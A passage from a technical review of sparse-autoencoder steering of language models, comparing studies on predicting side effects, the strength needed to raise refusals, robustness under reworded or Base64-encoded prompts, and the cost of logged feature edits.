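With Ferrao and colleagues' adapter, the 2B model kept its TruthfulQA score but lost most of its mathematical ability, so the lack of a math benchmark in DSPA's evaluation matters. Running GSM8K on the three models with and without DSPA's edits would test for a similar loss. Its 1,319 problems are enough to reliably detect a drop of about 5 points.

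### Predicting side effects before steering

Concern about the side effects of steering predates DSPA. In 2024, Wolf and colleagues analysed the trade-off between alignment and ability, Anthropic published a study on using feature steering to reduce social bias, and O'Brien and colleagues used SAE features to steer refusals. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites the O'Brien study as a case where steering improved a safety behaviour but degraded unrelated abilities. Researchers usually discover such effects only by steering a model and measuring what changed. Duan asked whether a feature's properties could predict them beforehand.

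The experiment covered 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan added one unit of its decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages and measured two things. Stability is high when the edit changes the next-token scores in a similar way in every passage. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change, then

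$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\big|.$$

Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of the change in the next-token scores. An edit that moves six such features and changes the scores by an average of 12 has a collateral spread of 0.5.

A simple regression then predicted these measurements from statistics that can be computed without steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features. The toy SAE from earlier shows why closeness might matter. Its third feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), so lowering that feature by 1 lowers the activation by 0.6 along the first feature's direction and 0.8 along the second's. This changes the input to any later component that reads either direction.

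The predictions were moderately accurate. The predicted and measured numbers of later features disturbed had a rank correlation of 0.38 on Gemma-2-2B and between 0.56 and 0.63 on the other models. Duan then ranked new features by these predictions and steered with those predicted to be cleanest and messiest, using fresh passages.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
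|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Choosing features this way improved both stability and collateral spread on GPT-2-small, but only stability on Pythia-70M. On the two larger models it improved only collateral spread, which fell by 26% on Llama-3.1-8B and 4% on Gemma-2-2B. Part of the 4% reduction may reflect a difference in the overall size of the effects. Gemma-2-2B is the only one of these models on which Wedgwood and colleagues tested DSPA. The best single predictor also varied by model, so a developer would have to refit the regression for each new model.

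The low stability on the larger models is at least as important. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of about 78 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. Adding the same direction therefore changed the next-token scores very differently from one passage to another. If this is also true of larger edits, it is another reason not to rely on a feature's label to predict what steering will do.

Duan only added directions and didn't test answers to users, while DSPA only lowers features that are already active. One could repeat the experiment on the 83 features in DSPA's pool for Gemma-2-9B by lowering each one where it is active in an answer. That would show which features DSPA could drop from its list with the least loss.

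### Features that are easy to steer

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong an edit each feature needs to increase refusals. Features that need only a weak edit might seem safer, because a weaker edit should do less damage. The researchers added each feature's direction at strengths from 0.25 to 20 while the model responded to 100 unsafe requests, and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours. A negative correlation in the table means that more crowded features needed less strength.

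| Model and layer | Features tested | Never reached the threshold | Rank correlation of crowding with required strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 100 | 12% | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 100 | 27% | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 75 | 3% | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 100 | 46% | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 300 | 0% | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 300 | 0% | −0.220 |

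Khan and colleagues attribute this to the same overlap that causes side effects. Adding a crowded feature's direction also pushes the model along its neighbours' directions, and if those neighbours also promote refusal, the feature needs less strength. In Duan's experiment on GPT-2-small, crowding was the best single predictor of how many later features an edit disturbed (rank correlation 0.47). The features that are easiest to steer may therefore also cause the most disturbance.

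But this comparison uses the same strength for every feature, while a user would want to compare features at the strengths that produce the same result. Suppose a crowded feature disturbs three others per unit of strength and needs a strength of 2, while an isolated one disturbs one per unit and needs 5. The total disturbance is then almost the same, 6 for the crowded feature and 5 for the isolated one. Neither study measured side effects at the strength each feature needs. Duan's single strength of 1 may also have been too weak, since no feature at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B reached the refusal threshold below a strength of 2.

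Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work, but their data contain a sign of damage. At layer 20, they discarded about 24% of the results because the outputs were too short, repeated one token many times or were very improbable text, and they calculated the refusal rate from the rest. A feature can therefore count as easy to steer even if steering it garbles a substantial share of the answers.

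Khan and colleagues excluded layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where DSPA makes its edits, from their main analysis because so many outputs broke down there. This doesn't show that DSPA is unsafe at that layer, because they only increased feature activations, and in DSPA's own strength experiment, high strengths did much less harm when it only ablated features.

### One strength for every prompt

An edit can also do harm, or stop working, when users phrase their requests in ways the developer didn't test. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose one strength for each steering method on separate data, then kept it fixed for all their tests. To pass, a method must produce the wanted behaviour reliably on ordinary prompts, preserve general abilities, and still work when the prompt changes. All the methods add a dense vector and none uses an SAE, so the results concern steering in general.

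Ding and colleagues combined the three tests for two methods, CAA and ITI, on refusal questions. CAA adds a mean-difference vector. ITI, mentioned earlier as a way to choose attention heads, here also adds a vector at one layer. The scores are the average probability the model assigns to the wanted answer. Base64 encodes the prompt as a string of letters and digits.

| Model and method | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Share kept | Abilities preserved | Robust |
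|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CAA | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | yes | no |
| Llama-2-7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% | no | no |
| Llama-2-13B, CAA | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% | yes | no |
| Llama-2-13B, ITI | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 65% | no | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAA | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ITI | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 75% | no | no |
| Gemma-7B, CAA | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% | yes | yes |
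| Gemma-7B, ITI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 72% | no | no |

Steering raised the average probability in all eight combinations, but none passed the test of reliable control, which also requires a large enough improvement and consistent results across questions.

The robustness verdicts are less informative than they look because they depend on the worst result, which in all eight cases was the Base64 one. All the Base64 scores lie between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give, so the models probably couldn't read the encoded questions, which would leave steering nothing to act on. Gemma-7B with CAA passed mainly because its score started low, so its fall from 0.58 to 0.48 was proportionally smaller than a fall from 0.77 to 0.51.

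Refusal scores kept at least 92% of their value under role-play prompts and reworded templates. Scores on hallucination questions fell further, with a role-play prompt lowering Llama-2-7B's score from 0.78 to 0.67 with CAA and from 0.83 to 0.68 with ITI. Dense steering is therefore somewhat fragile even when the model can read the prompt.

The results on general abilities are more useful for judging DSPA. CAA preserved these abilities on all four models, while ITI preserved them on none. Both methods add a single vector to the activations, so the harm must depend on the vector's direction and strength. Ding and colleagues suggest that ITI's vector overlaps more with directions the model uses to answer ability questions.

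A developer could check DSPA for the same problem by calculating the cosine between the direction of each of its 83 features and the direction that most favours right answers over wrong ones on GSM8K. Features with a large cosine would be candidates for removal from the list.

### Whether visible edits must cost quality

A program can run an SAE beside the model and save the active features without changing the model's output, as long as it writes nothing back. If it edits features and adds only the resulting change in the SAE's decoded output to the model's activations, any loss of quality comes from the edits.

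A short calculation shows how strength and the number of features combine. Suppose a program lowers $k$ features by the same amount $a$, their directions have length 1, and each pair of directions has a cosine of $c$. The activation then moves by

$$\|\Delta\mathbf{h}\| = a\sqrt{k\,(1 + (k-1)\,c)}.$$

DSPA lowers up to 16 features, each by at most 0.2 times the largest feature activation at the token. If the features' directions are at right angles, the model's activation moves by at most 0.8 times that largest feature activation. If each pair of directions has a cosine of 0.2, the limit doubles to 1.6 times. Most of DSPA's features concern openings, hedges and connecting phrases, so their directions may well overlap. Halving the strength halves the limit, but how much removing features reduces it depends on the overlap. The actual movement is usually smaller than these limits because DSPA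 skips inactive features and never lowers one below zero.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that editing every token can reduce answer quality however carefully one chooses the strength. They trained dense vectors to be added at only a few prompt tokens. With their training method, these vectors scored higher on AxBench than vectors added at every token, and better balanced preserving general ability with resisting attacks.

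Restricting DSPA to the prompt would shorten its log and might reduce the damage. But it might also leave little to edit, because many of DSPA's features are for phrases that open an answer and may not be active in the prompt. Editing only the first 20 tokens of the answer would be a more natural test, since several of DSPA's most visible changes occur there.

A developer can therefore keep a complete record of the edits without reducing quality. A complete account of the model's computation at that layer is harder to get, because with additive editing, whatever the SAE misses still influences the answer without appearing among the features. Duan notes that earlier work found much of this missing part to be predictable from the original activation, so it isn't just random noise. To make every influence at that layer appear as a feature, a developer would have to replace the activation with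 the SAE's output and accept the reconstruction error at every token.
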